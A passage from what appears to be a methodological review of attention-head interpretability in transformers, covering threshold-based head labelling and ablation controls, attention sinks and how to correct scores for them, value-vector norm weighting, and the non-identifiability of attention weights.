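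2. Compute the selectivity of every head for six patterns, including induction and previous-token attention.
3. Ablate the selected heads together. Compare the result with ablating equally many random heads from the same layers, and with ablating every head in those layers.

The ranking indicates how specialised a head is in general and can miss heads of a particular type. In Pythia 410M, only 3 of the 11 heads with an induction selectivity of 50 or more were in the ranking's top 30. For larger models, Xu therefore screens every head for one pattern at a time. Otherwise, attention to the first token would dominate the classification.

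Xu discards heads with a selectivity below 2, assigns a head to a type if its selectivity is above 30, and includes it in the induction circuit if it is above 50. The value of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where ablating all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy on the induction test from 3.7 per cent to zero. Xu then applied the same value to three larger models and checked it afterwards.

For the low threshold, Xu drew 500 random target positions per model and took the 99th percentile of the resulting selectivities, which was below 2 in every model. A selectivity of 2 means twice the attention a position would get if attention were spread evenly. On these inputs that is less than 1 per cent of a head's attention, so exceeding the threshold is a weak requirement. In Pythia 1B, 33 of the 128 heads exceed it, where chance would give about one. Ablating the 11 heads with a selectivity of at least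 10 already reduced accuracy to zero, so the experiment can't show whether the other 22 contribute.

The next table gives the results of the sweep as correct predictions out of 2,000.

| Model | Intact | Ablating heads at 100 or more | At 50 or more | At 30 or more | At 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 | – | 5 (3 heads) | 1 (6 heads) | 0 (11 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 1 (2 heads) | 1 (3 heads) | 1 | 1 |
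| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | about 1 (3 heads) | 0 (4 heads) | 0 (4 heads) | 0 |

In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. In Pythia 1B, a threshold of 50 selects three heads and a threshold of 30 selects six, which Xu takes as the full causal circuit. The evidence for the additional three heads is four predictions out of 2,000. The intact models solve only 1 to 5 per cent of the problems, too few to measure what each further head adds. There is much better evidence that a handful of heads accounts for nearly all the correct predictions.

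The random controls varied widely. When Xu replaced the 11 heads of Pythia 1B with 11 random heads from the same layers, accuracy rose from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. Eight more draws gave accuracies from 0.65 to 28.30 per cent, and Xu found no consistent explanation. In OLMoE, a single draw of four random heads produced a drop nearly three-quarters as large as the four selected heads did. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or surprising effect. It would be safer to do this every time, because you can't tell from a single draw whether it is typical.

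### Variation between samples and training runs

Studies average prefix-matching scores over very different numbers of random sequences: 4 in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), 5 in Crosbie and Shutova's work, 30 in the sycophancy paper and 40 in the SLAM-ASR one. If a head's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 between sequences, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about ±0.08 with 4 sequences and ±0.016 with 40. The wider interval matters little for a head that scores 0.9 but can change the label of a head near the threshold. This calculation treats each sequence as one sample because the attention weights within a sequence are not independent.

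A head's label can also depend on the query position. Xu labelled the heads of a 124-million-parameter model from the last position of each input, then repeated the classification at five positions. Of 14 heads labelled as attending to the current position, 11 kept the label at all five, as did 7 of 9 previous-token heads. Makou and colleagues found similar instability in whole circuits. When they repeated an extraction under the same conditions, the circuits differed but worked equally well. They suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most extractions, a rule that would also work for head labels.

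When a model is retrained, the same function can end up in different heads. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, with a different random seed each time, on stories that sometimes asked for a code word given earlier. In one run the spectral ranking picked four heads in the first layer, and in the other five it picked heads in the last three layers. A label therefore applies only to the trained model it was measured on, and a claim about where such heads usually form should be based on several training runs.

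The first-layer heads also show the risk of reusing a threshold on other inputs. Their selectivities for the code word were 42, 43, 76 and 95, and no other head in the layer exceeded 18. Any threshold between 18 and 42 selects all four, but Xu's induction threshold of 50 would drop two. Ablating all four reduced accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while ablating only the most important one reduced it to 60 per cent.

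### Checking whether a conclusion survives a change of threshold

When scores decline without a gap, as they often do in the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads just above a threshold resemble those just below it, so any threshold is arbitrary. A study can still use labels if its conclusion holds across a reasonable range of thresholds.

1. State the conclusion as something computable from the set of labelled heads, such as its size, its typical layer or the effect of ablating it.
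2. Fix the range of thresholds before computing the result. The highest score under the null is a natural lower end, and a weight of 0.5, at which the target gets half of the head's attention, is a reasonable upper end.
3. Choose the heads on one set of inputs and compute the result on another.
4. Repeat the calculation at five or more thresholds, giving the number of heads at each and, for ablations, the results of several random draws.
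5. Repeat it with new random sequences, a different input length and, if possible, a model trained from another seed.
6. Report the range in which the conclusion holds. If it holds only in a narrow one, drop the label and relate the score itself to the outcome across all heads.

Bajaj and colleagues ablate progressively more heads from the top of the ranking rather than relying on a single cutoff. They draw their random controls from outside the top 300, so that heads that narrowly missed selection don't end up in the control group. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* draws controls from the same layers as the selected heads. This controls for depth, but the control group can include the head ranked just below the cutoff. A researcher can combine the two methods by drawing controls from the same layers and excluding heads ranked just below the cutoff.

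In Xu's results for Pythia 1B, ablating the labelled heads removes more than 90 per cent of the correct predictions at thresholds of 10, 30 and 50. The number of induction heads, however, depends on the threshold. The model has three only at 50, compared with six at 30 and eleven at 10.

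## Correcting for attention to start, separator and punctuation tokens

Selectivity compares a head's attention to its target with the share the target would get if attention were spread evenly, but trained heads rarely spread the rest of their attention evenly. In most GPT-style models, most of the rest goes to the first token, and in BERT much of it goes to the separators between texts. An accurate head can look weak if the score ignores this, but correcting for it carelessly can make a nearly inactive head look accurate.

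### Why unused attention collects on one token

Suppose a head attends from direct objects to their verbs, and the current word is an adverb. No position matches, but softmax still makes the weights add up to one. If the head spread them evenly, it would add a blend of all the value vectors to the residual stream. It adds almost nothing if the weight goes to an attention sink s with a very small value vector:

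output_i = A(i,s) W_O v_s + Σ_{j≠s} A(i,j) W_O v_j

The first term is small because v_s is small, and the second is small because little weight is left for the other tokens, so this state is a no-op.

Clark and colleagues proposed this no-op explanation for BERT, in which over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention. Over 90 per cent of the separators' own attention went to themselves and each other, which is evidence against another explanation they considered, that separators collect information about the whole text for other heads to read. The direct-object head 8-10 fits the no-op explanation better, because in that head words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator.

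They also measured how much the attention weights matter, using the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each weight. By the output formula, this gradient is

∂L/∂A(i,j) = g_iᵀ W_O v_j

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, its gradients become very small. Attending slightly more or less to the separator therefore hardly changes BERT's predictions. A small value vector would explain this, but so would a long one pointing in a direction that later layers ignore. The gradient also describes a tiny change in one weight with the others held fixed, which softmax never permits. The test supports the no-op account without settling it.

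### The first token in GPT-style models

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on text of unlimited length. When they saved memory by keeping the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158 on a long book. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

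The damage was so severe because softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If a sink holds 0.995 of a row, removing it multiplies all the other weights by 200, and a head that was contributing almost nothing now contributes at full strength. Llama-2-7B needed about four initial tokens for full recovery, which suggests that it spreads its sink over several positions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a consistent first token in training. When they trained a small model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, keeping that one token was enough.

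*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measures how common sinks are. It averages each head's attention to the first token over all rows and counts the head as having a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. The table gives the percentage of such heads on three kinds of input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
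| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Using random tokens does not remove the attention sink, so the sink also affects prefix-matching scores. Repeating a single token does remove it in the last three models, because their position encoding leaves identical tokens with identical internal vectors. Every position then looks like the first, and attention spreads over all of them.

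In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, as the no-op account predicts. Gu and colleagues also tested the account by training models of about 60 million parameters. In one version, they gave each head an extra learned key and fixed its value vector at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.2 per cent to zero, while 73.3 per cent had one on the extra key. When they instead fixed the extra value at a long enough vector, the sink moved back to the first token. The loss stayed nearly the same throughout. These models evidently learned to put spare attention where it least affected the output.

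Gu and colleagues also tested the role of normalisation by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight independently. The share of heads with a sink fell to 0.4 per cent. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled the weights in each row to sum to one, the share was 30.2 per cent.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token, which serves as a no-op. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

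They also propose that sinks help the model as a whole by slowing the mixing of information between positions. Each attention layer mixes some information, and too much mixing over many layers makes the positions hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors if the prompt had no start token. This explanation is compatible with the no-op account, which concerns single heads. The mixing explanation predicts more sinks in larger models, and with a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with a sink was 46 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. These models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters.

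In their training experiments, omitting the start token at test time cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.8 to 0.05 per cent, and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, in a model trained with that token always in first position. A model trained without a fixed start token used whichever token came first as the sink. Researchers should therefore score a model with the same start token it had in training. A missing sink may explain why Olsson and colleagues got abnormally low prefix-matching scores for some heads when they left the start token out.

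### Two proofs about no-ops

A lemma in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* by Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) makes precise how small a sink's value must be. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the sink and its output has length at most δ. If V is the length of the longest projected value vector W_O v_j, then

|W_O v_s| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the other tokens hold at most ε of the attention and their projected values are no longer than V, they can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution. When all the attention is on the sink and the output is exactly zero, the sink's projected value must therefore be zero. The limit is much looser when the sink holds only part of the attention. With V = 10 and zero output, the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.05 if the sink holds 0.995 of the attention, but it could be as long as 2.5 if the sink holds 0.80. A sink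 weight of 0.80 is thus weak evidence that the sink's value is negligible, even in a head whose output is known to be zero.

The lemma assumes a head that already has a sink. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) asks whether a head could perform a conditional task without one. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does. At a position marked as a trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens up to and including the trigger, except the start token. At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that if the worst-case error of a one-layer softmax model is small enough, then with high probability the model puts nearly all of its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position.

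The proof is by contradiction. If a non-trigger position put substantial attention on ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero for the output to be zero. But the model computes the average at the trigger from those same value vectors, so they can't be close to zero. With ReLU attention, the attention weights can all be zero, and a one-layer model can solve the task exactly without putting any attention on the start token.

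For deeper models, Ran-Milo proves only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some non-trigger position. The models in the proof have no feed-forward networks, and the task requires an output arbitrarily close to zero, whereas a small output from a real head may be harmless. The theorem shows that softmax can force a sink to form, but not that every sink in a trained language model forms for this reason.

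### Sinks that carry information

A sink with a substantial value vector, by contrast, adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it, and later layers can use this addition as a label. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) calls this "catch, tag, and release". For one prompt, Zhang and colleagues found two sinks in a layer 3 head of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. The head's outputs fell into two groups according to which sink each token had attended to, and this grouping was still visible in layer 17.

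They also constructed a two-layer model that averages only the numbers after a separator. In the first layer, each number after the separator attends to it and receives a tag. The second layer averages the tagged numbers. Here the separator is a sink, but removing its contribution would destroy the information about which numbers to average.

The evidence that language models depend on such tags is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of compressing Phi-3 Medium and found that the compressed models that lost some sinks also gained less from worked examples in the prompt. But the compression methods change many other things in the model, so the lost sinks may not be the cause of the smaller gain. The grouped outputs in layer 17 show that the tags are still there, but don't show whether later heads read them.

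Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op account describes the sink on the first token, while tagging describes sinks that appear later and depend on the text. Others think that even the first token may carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites both work that treats the sink as a no-op and work that finds global information in it.

Fesser and colleagues propose to distinguish two kinds of attention sink by the length of the sink's value vector and by whether the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. They found both kinds in DINOv2-G, an image model. One group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, and the other had value vectors of ordinary length. Setting the first group's values to zero changed the model's final representations little, but replacing them with ordinary values disrupted those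 representations. The representations were also sensitive to removing the second group. This is good causal evidence that identical-looking attention patterns can have different functions, though it comes from image models with bidirectional attention.

A sink can matter even when its value vector is fairly short. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, have an average value length of 2.36, against 7.60 for other tokens. If such a sink receives 0.80 of the attention, its contribution has length 0.80 × 2.36 = 1.9, while the other tokens together contribute at most 0.20 × 7.60 = 1.5. These figures leave out the output matrix W_O. Norm-weighted attention does the same calculation for every token, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector.

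### How sinks distort scores

Attention sinks lower raw scores. A head that puts 0.80 of its attention on the start token and 0.15 on its target scores 0.15, although the target receives three-quarters of the remaining attention. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would exclude this head.

These tokens also score highest when patterns are compared. On 256 tokens, this head has a selectivity of 0.80 × 255 = 204 for the first token and 0.15 × 255 = 38 for its target. Both exceed Xu's threshold of 30 for assigning a type, but a rule that picks the highest value labels it a first-token head. At least 70 per cent of heads got that label in Pythia 410M and the three larger models, so Xu screened those models for one pattern at a time. The problem varies with depth. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model tested, and Xiao and colleagues saw mainly local attention in the first two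 layers of Llama-2-7B.

The sink can also distort accuracy scores based on the most-attended word, because it may get the largest weight. Clark and colleagues therefore ignored BERT's special tokens when they scored grammatical relations, though they note that this made little difference for most heads. This is probably because they scored each relation only on words that have it, where a specialised head is active and doesn't need a sink.

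### Finding the sinks first

Tokens other than the start token may also need to be excluded. In BERT, early heads often attend to the classification token that opens the text, middle heads to the separator, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, lists initial tokens, strong delimiters and words with little meaning as typical sinks in GPT-style models. In diffusion language models the sink is often a masked token and moves from one generation step to the next, so there is no fixed position to exclude.

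Su and colleagues define a sink as a token whose total incoming attention exceeds τ times the average over all tokens, and mention 1,000 as a value for τ. Taken literally, this fails on short inputs. Each of the L rows sums to one, so the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than L. On a text of 500 tokens, nothing could qualify. Gu and colleagues' measure is easier to use:

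α_k = (1/(T − k + 1)) Σ_{i=k}^{T} A(i,k)

This is the mean attention to position k from the rows that can attend to it, in a causal model run on a text of T tokens. It lies between zero and one. Near the end of the text it averages over few rows, so high values there mean little.

A token that receives a lot of attention may still be a head's real target. The rhyming head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, attends to line breaks because they mark where earlier lines ended. Excluding all punctuation from its scores would remove the behaviour under study. A safer rule is to exclude a token only if it receives attention from queries of every kind and has a short value vector in the head being scored.

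### Three corrections compared

The most common correction drops the sink and rescales the other weights to sum to one:

Ã(i,j) = A(i,j) / (1 − A(i,s))

If a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the sink and 0.15 on the target, its corrected score is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. If another head puts 0.995 on the sink and 0.004 on the target, its corrected score is 0.004 / 0.005 = 0.80. After correction, the second head scores slightly higher, although only 0.5 per cent of its attention is outside the sink.

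Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what the rescaling leaves out. If the sink's value is zero, the head's output is

output_i = (1 − A(i,s)) Σ_{j≠s} Ã(i,j) W_O v_j

The corrected weights describe the mixture of tokens that the head reads, and the factor 1 − A(i,s) sets how strongly it writes that mixture. In the example, the factor is 0.20 for the first head and 0.005 for the second, so if their value vectors are alike, the first writes 40 times as strongly. Fu and colleagues average this factor over all tokens to measure how active a head is. They report that setting the first token's value to zero reduces language models' performance only slightly, which supports the assumption behind the formula.

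Very high sink weights can also cause rounding errors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, numbers just below one are 1/256 apart, so 0.995 is stored as about 0.9961. Subtracting that from one gives 0.0039, and the corrected weight on the target becomes 1.02, above the maximum possible weight of one. Summing the non-sink weights directly, or computing the softmax in 32-bit precision, prevents this.

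Another method is to score only the rows in which the head is active, for example those with less than half of their attention on the sink. The table compares the methods on three invented heads. In every row, heads A and B have the weights from the example. Head C is active in one row in five, where it puts 0.75 of its attention on the target and 0.05 on the sink. In its other rows, it puts 0.9875 on the sink and nothing on the target.

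| Measure | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| Mean sink weight | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Rescaled in each row, then averaged | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Mean target weight / (1 − mean sink weight) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Share of active rows | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Raw score in active rows | – | – | 0.75 |

For head C, it matters whether rescaling comes before or after averaging. Rescaling each row first gives the inactive rows as much influence as the active ones, although the head writes almost nothing in them. Dividing the mean attention to the target by the mean attention outside the sink instead weights each row by its attention outside the sink. But neither the raw score nor this ratio can distinguish C from A, which attends weakly to its target all the time; that requires looking at the active rows separately.

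Scoring only active rows suits heads that work on only some text, but the result depends on the cut-off. Head A has no active rows at a cut-off of 0.5, but all of its rows are active at 0.9. Researchers should report the share of rows that pass alongside the score, because a head can score highly on the 1 per cent of rows where it is active. They should also select rows by sink weight or by a property of the input, never by attention to the target, which would guarantee a high score.

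The simplest option is to leave the score unchanged and report the mean sink weight beside it. Readers can then compute the ratio of means and see that head B is almost inactive. This is the best default for a table of many heads. The rescaled score is useful for showing which tokens a head attends to when it isn't attending to the sink, provided that the sink's value vector is small.

### Models with learned sinks or gates

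Some recent models no longer need a real token as a sink. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS adds a learned number b to the softmax of each head, as Fu and colleagues describe:

A(i,j) = exp s(i,j) / (exp b + Σ_m exp s(i,m))

The extra term takes up attention, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, but it has no value vector and adds nothing to the head's output. In the worked row for "down" in "The cat sat down", the exponentials were 4, 1, 14 and 1. If exp b is 20, the total rises from 20 to 40 and the weight on "sat" falls from 0.70 to 0.35. Dividing by the row sum, 0.50, restores 0.70. The row sum measures how active the head is, so a researcher should report it in place of the sink weight. Code that assumes every row sums to one will give misleading baselines for these models.

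Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention instead. Its weights still sum to one, but the model multiplies each head's output by a gate between zero and one, which it computes from the vector at the query position. A head can therefore put all its attention on the target and write nothing because the gate is closed. The attention pattern contains no sign of this. To correct for it, one can weight each row by its gate:

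score = Σ G_i A(i, target) / Σ G_i

If the gate is 0.9 in a row with a target weight of 0.2, and 0.1 in a row with a target weight of 1.0, the plain average of the target weights is 0.60, but the gate-weighted score is (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.28. Reports should include the mean gate beside the score, as they should the mean sink weight for an ordinary model.

Inactive heads remain common in both designs. Fu and colleagues found many heads with low average activity in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B, as in Llama 3.1 8B. Gating also doesn't always remove sinks. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues studied, it removed the sinks that acted as no-ops but increased the number that distributed shared information.

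## Accounting for value vectors and non-identifiable weights

A head can give a sink token most of its attention and take almost nothing from it. For any other token too, the attention weight may not match the token's contribution to the output, for two reasons. Value vectors differ in length and direction, so equal weights can add very different amounts to the output. And on a long input, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output, so the head's weights cannot be determined from the output.

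### Weighting attention by the length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds to the head's output:

contribution(i,j) = |A(i,j) W_O v_j| = A(i,j) |W_O v_j|

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a separator whose projected value vector W_O v_j has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 on a noun whose projected value vector has length 5. Their contributions to the head's output have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The noun gets a ninth of the separator's attention but contributes more than five times as much.

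Dividing each contribution by the total for its row gives numbers that sum to one, which can replace the weights in any pattern score. In this example, they are 0.15 for the separator and 0.85 for the noun. Norm weighting also helps with the sink problem. Heads A and B in the last section, with 0.80 and 0.995 of their attention on the sink, scored 0.75 and 0.80 after rescaling. If the sink's vector is a tenth as long as every other token's, their norm-weighted scores are 0.54 and 0.04, which separates the two heads. But if the sink's vector has length zero, head B's score returns to 0.80, so a norm-weighted score should be reported with the row's total before division.

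### Special tokens and frequent words in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The standard deviation of the projected value vectors' lengths was on average 22 per cent of the mean. The lengths varied most in head 4 of layer 2, where they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The vectors entering the heads varied about half as much, so most of the variation comes from the heads' value and output matrices.

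Vector length was almost unrelated to attention weight for most tokens, but special tokens and punctuation tended to have shorter vectors the more attention they received.

| Token type | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

These tokens get a large share of BERT's attention, but their contributions are generally small. This supports the no-op explanation more directly than Clark and colleagues' gradients do, because it rules out the possibility that separators contribute a long vector that later layers ignore. The same mismatch appears in newer models. Zhang and colleagues measured value vectors in two diffusion language models, Dream and LLaDA. In Dream, the vectors average 3.15 in length at sinks and 7.79 elsewhere. Su and colleagues define a sink by this mismatch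 between attention and contribution, although their formula uses only attention.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT's value vectors tend to be shorter for common words. When they ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank correlated with vector length at 0.75 but with attention weight at only 0.06. Excluding special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. A score based on attention weights will therefore tend to overstate how much a head takes from words like "the" compared with rarer words.

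### Word alignment in a translation model

Word alignment can be checked against human judgement, because annotators have marked which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer German-to-English model and, using the attention from each English position, took the German word with the largest weight, or the largest contribution, as the match. They scored the matches once for the English word the model had just read and once for the word it was about to produce. These are the alignment error rates (lower is better), averaged over five training runs.

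| Method | Word just read | Word about to be produced |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average layer | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Contributions, average layer | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| Weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Contributions, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Contributions, layer where they are largest | 25.0 | 83.0 |

Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the end-of-sentence token, which attracts large weights but has a short vector.

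Some of the improvement may come from taking the vectors' direction into account as well as their length. To combine the heads of a layer, Kobayashi and colleagues summed the weights in one method, but in the other they summed the weighted vectors and then took the length of the sum. If two heads write opposite vectors for the same word, their weights add up while their vectors cancel.

The last row of the table shows why size is an unreliable way to find important components. The layer with the largest contributions gave the best alignments for the word just read but very bad ones for the word about to be produced. A layer with large contributions may be doing a different job from the one under study.

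### What length leaves out

Suppose three tokens add the weighted vectors (0.4, 0), (−0.4, 0) and (0, 0.1), whose lengths are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The first two cancel, so the output is (0, 0.1), which is the vector from the token with the shortest one.

One way to include direction is to measure how far each vector points along the output:

share(i,j) = A(i,j) |W_O v_j| cos θ_j / |output_i|

where θ_j is the angle between the token's vector and the output. The shares sum to one and can be negative. In the example they are 0, 0 and 1. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines length and direction in this spirit. In the LLaMA models it tests, the first token's average share is largest when measured by attention, smaller when lengths are included and smaller again when direction is included too. The product of relative length and cosine similarity explains 72.5 per cent of the variance in the first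 token's contribution.

Directional shares can also miss a token's effect on the output. The second token's share is zero, yet removing its vector from the sum would change the output from (0, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1), which is about four times as long. Measures of this kind also don't show whether later layers use the output. Testing that requires an ablation or a score that projects the output onto the model's answer.

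The lengths of value vectors also depend on how a model's constant terms are split between its biases. BERT adds a fixed bias vector b to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, this adds W_O b to the output at every position, whatever the attention pattern. Moving this constant into the layer's output bias would change the length of every value vector but not the model's behaviour. For example, suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and have one-number values of 2 and 0, so their contributions have lengths 1 and 0. If 1 of each value is bias and moves to the output, the values become 1 and −1, and both contributions have length 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the output bias because it is the same for all tokens. The same argument applies to the value bias, which they keep, so researchers should remove it before comparing lengths.

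*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) builds on the same work but uses a different measure, the length of a head's whole output before multiplication by W_O, averaged over the tokens of a text. This measures how active the head is after any cancellation, but not which tokens it read from. The paper tests causal importance separately by setting the head's output to zero. Other researchers have extended norm-based measures from single heads to whole layers.

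### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens whose values are single numbers, 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) give an output of 2, and so do weights of (1/2, 0, 1/2). Someone who saw only the output and the values could not tell whether the head had attended to the middle token.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call a head's weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are not identifiable whenever the input is long enough. Let n be the number of tokens and d_v the number of entries in a value vector.

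1. Stack the projected value vectors W_O v_j as the rows of a matrix T. If a is the row of attention weights, the head's output is aT.
2. Each row of T comes from a value vector with only d_v entries, so at most d_v rows of T can be linearly independent.
3. If n is greater than d_v, some rows are therefore combinations of others. This means that there are nonzero vectors z with zT = 0, and they fill a space of at least n − d_v dimensions, the left null space of T.
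4. For any such z, (a + z)T = aT. The weights a + z give the same output as a, and everything the model computes from that output is the same too.

Attention weights must also sum to one and can't be negative. The entries of z must add up to zero to keep the sum at one. This adds one equation, so at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions remain, and the result requires n to be greater than d_v + 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so adding a small enough multiple of z keeps them all non-negative. The largest permitted multiple is the smallest value of a_j / |z_j| over the negative entries of z.

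With values 1, 2 and 3, the only direction that satisfies both equations is z = (1, −2, 1). The weights

(1/3 + t, 1/3 − 2t, 1/3 + t)

give an output of 2 for every t from −1/3 to 1/6. At the two ends they are (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), so the output says nothing about the weight on the middle token. (Softmax never reaches exactly zero, but it can come as close as one likes.)

The same constraints can also leave the weights almost no freedom. If the output is 2.9, the weight on the third token must lie between 0.90 and 0.95. If the output is 3, the weights must be (0, 0, 1), an example of the exception that Brunner and colleagues note for some rows with all their weight on one token. Concentrated attention doesn't always restrict the weights this way, though. Weights of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) give an output of 2, which is possible with any middle weight from 0 to 1. The amount of freedom depends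 on whether the attended value lies between the others or beyond them. A sink's short value vector is likely to lie between the others, so a balanced mixture of ordinary tokens could replace it. For a head's target, a researcher can use linear programming to find the smallest and largest weights that would leave the output unchanged.

BERT's base model has value vectors of 64 entries, so on 128 tokens a row of weights can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output. In a GPT-style model, position i has only i weights to set, so with the same d_v the proof applies from position 66 onwards. A test on 25 random tokens written twice has only 50 tokens, which is too short, but the 200-token sequences that Yamagiwa and colleagues used on GPT-2 small are long enough. Weights on shorter inputs can still be ambiguous if value vectors coincide. For example, weight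 can move freely between two occurrences of a word that have the same value vector.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output:

effective attention = a − (projection of a onto the left null space of T)

In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention on inputs of up to 64 tokens, and the two become less correlated as inputs get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on the separator in the middle layers and the peak on punctuation in the late layers. In one layer 4 head, removing the null part took away the attention to special tokens and exposed a link from the verb "make" to a pronoun 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues warn against generalising from that one example.

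Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested the idea more widely, on BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks. They computed the null space with a singular value decomposition of each head's value matrix, which makes the method slow. They then sorted 1,000 attention matrices per task by appearance, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on 400 hand-labelled examples. The results for MRPC, a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, are percentages of matrices.

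| Pattern | Ordinary attention | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes (mostly special tokens) | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| Vertical and diagonal | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Diagonal | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Blocks (attention within each sentence) | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Mixed | 39.8 | 40.4 |

In the last layer, the separator lost its dominance on all but one task, and more of the weight fell on nouns, verbs and pronouns. Attention to the classification token stayed about the same. This is compatible with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the token contributes little, because a short vector that is linearly independent of the others reduces a contribution without putting any of the weight in the null space.

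The table's labels for effective attention matrices may be unreliable, because the classifier was trained only on ordinary ones. The size of the change is also puzzling, because the two kinds of attention should normally be the same for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and Brunner and colleagues report that inputs in the MRPC development set average 58. Sun and Marasović base this condition on the maximum input length, which they set to 128, so they may have included the padding added to short inputs. That padding would create a null space that the real tokens don't have.

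Effective attention can also be misleading, because it is the smallest set of coefficients that reproduces the output, and the head need not have attended in those proportions. If three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3 and equal attention weights, their effective attention is (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which sums to 6/7 and gives the third token three times as much as the first. If the output for the same values is 2.9, the second token gets 0.41, although no permissible weights could have given it more than 0.10. Effective attention also depends on the value bias. Moving a constant of 2 from the values to the output bias changes the values to −1, 0 and 1, and the effective attention for equal weights becomes (0, 0, 0).

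### Replies to the proof

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof only requires alternative weights to give the same output. The head must also be able to produce those weights from queries and keys. If each query and key has d_k entries, the matrix of raw scores has rank at most d_k, which limits the patterns a head can form.

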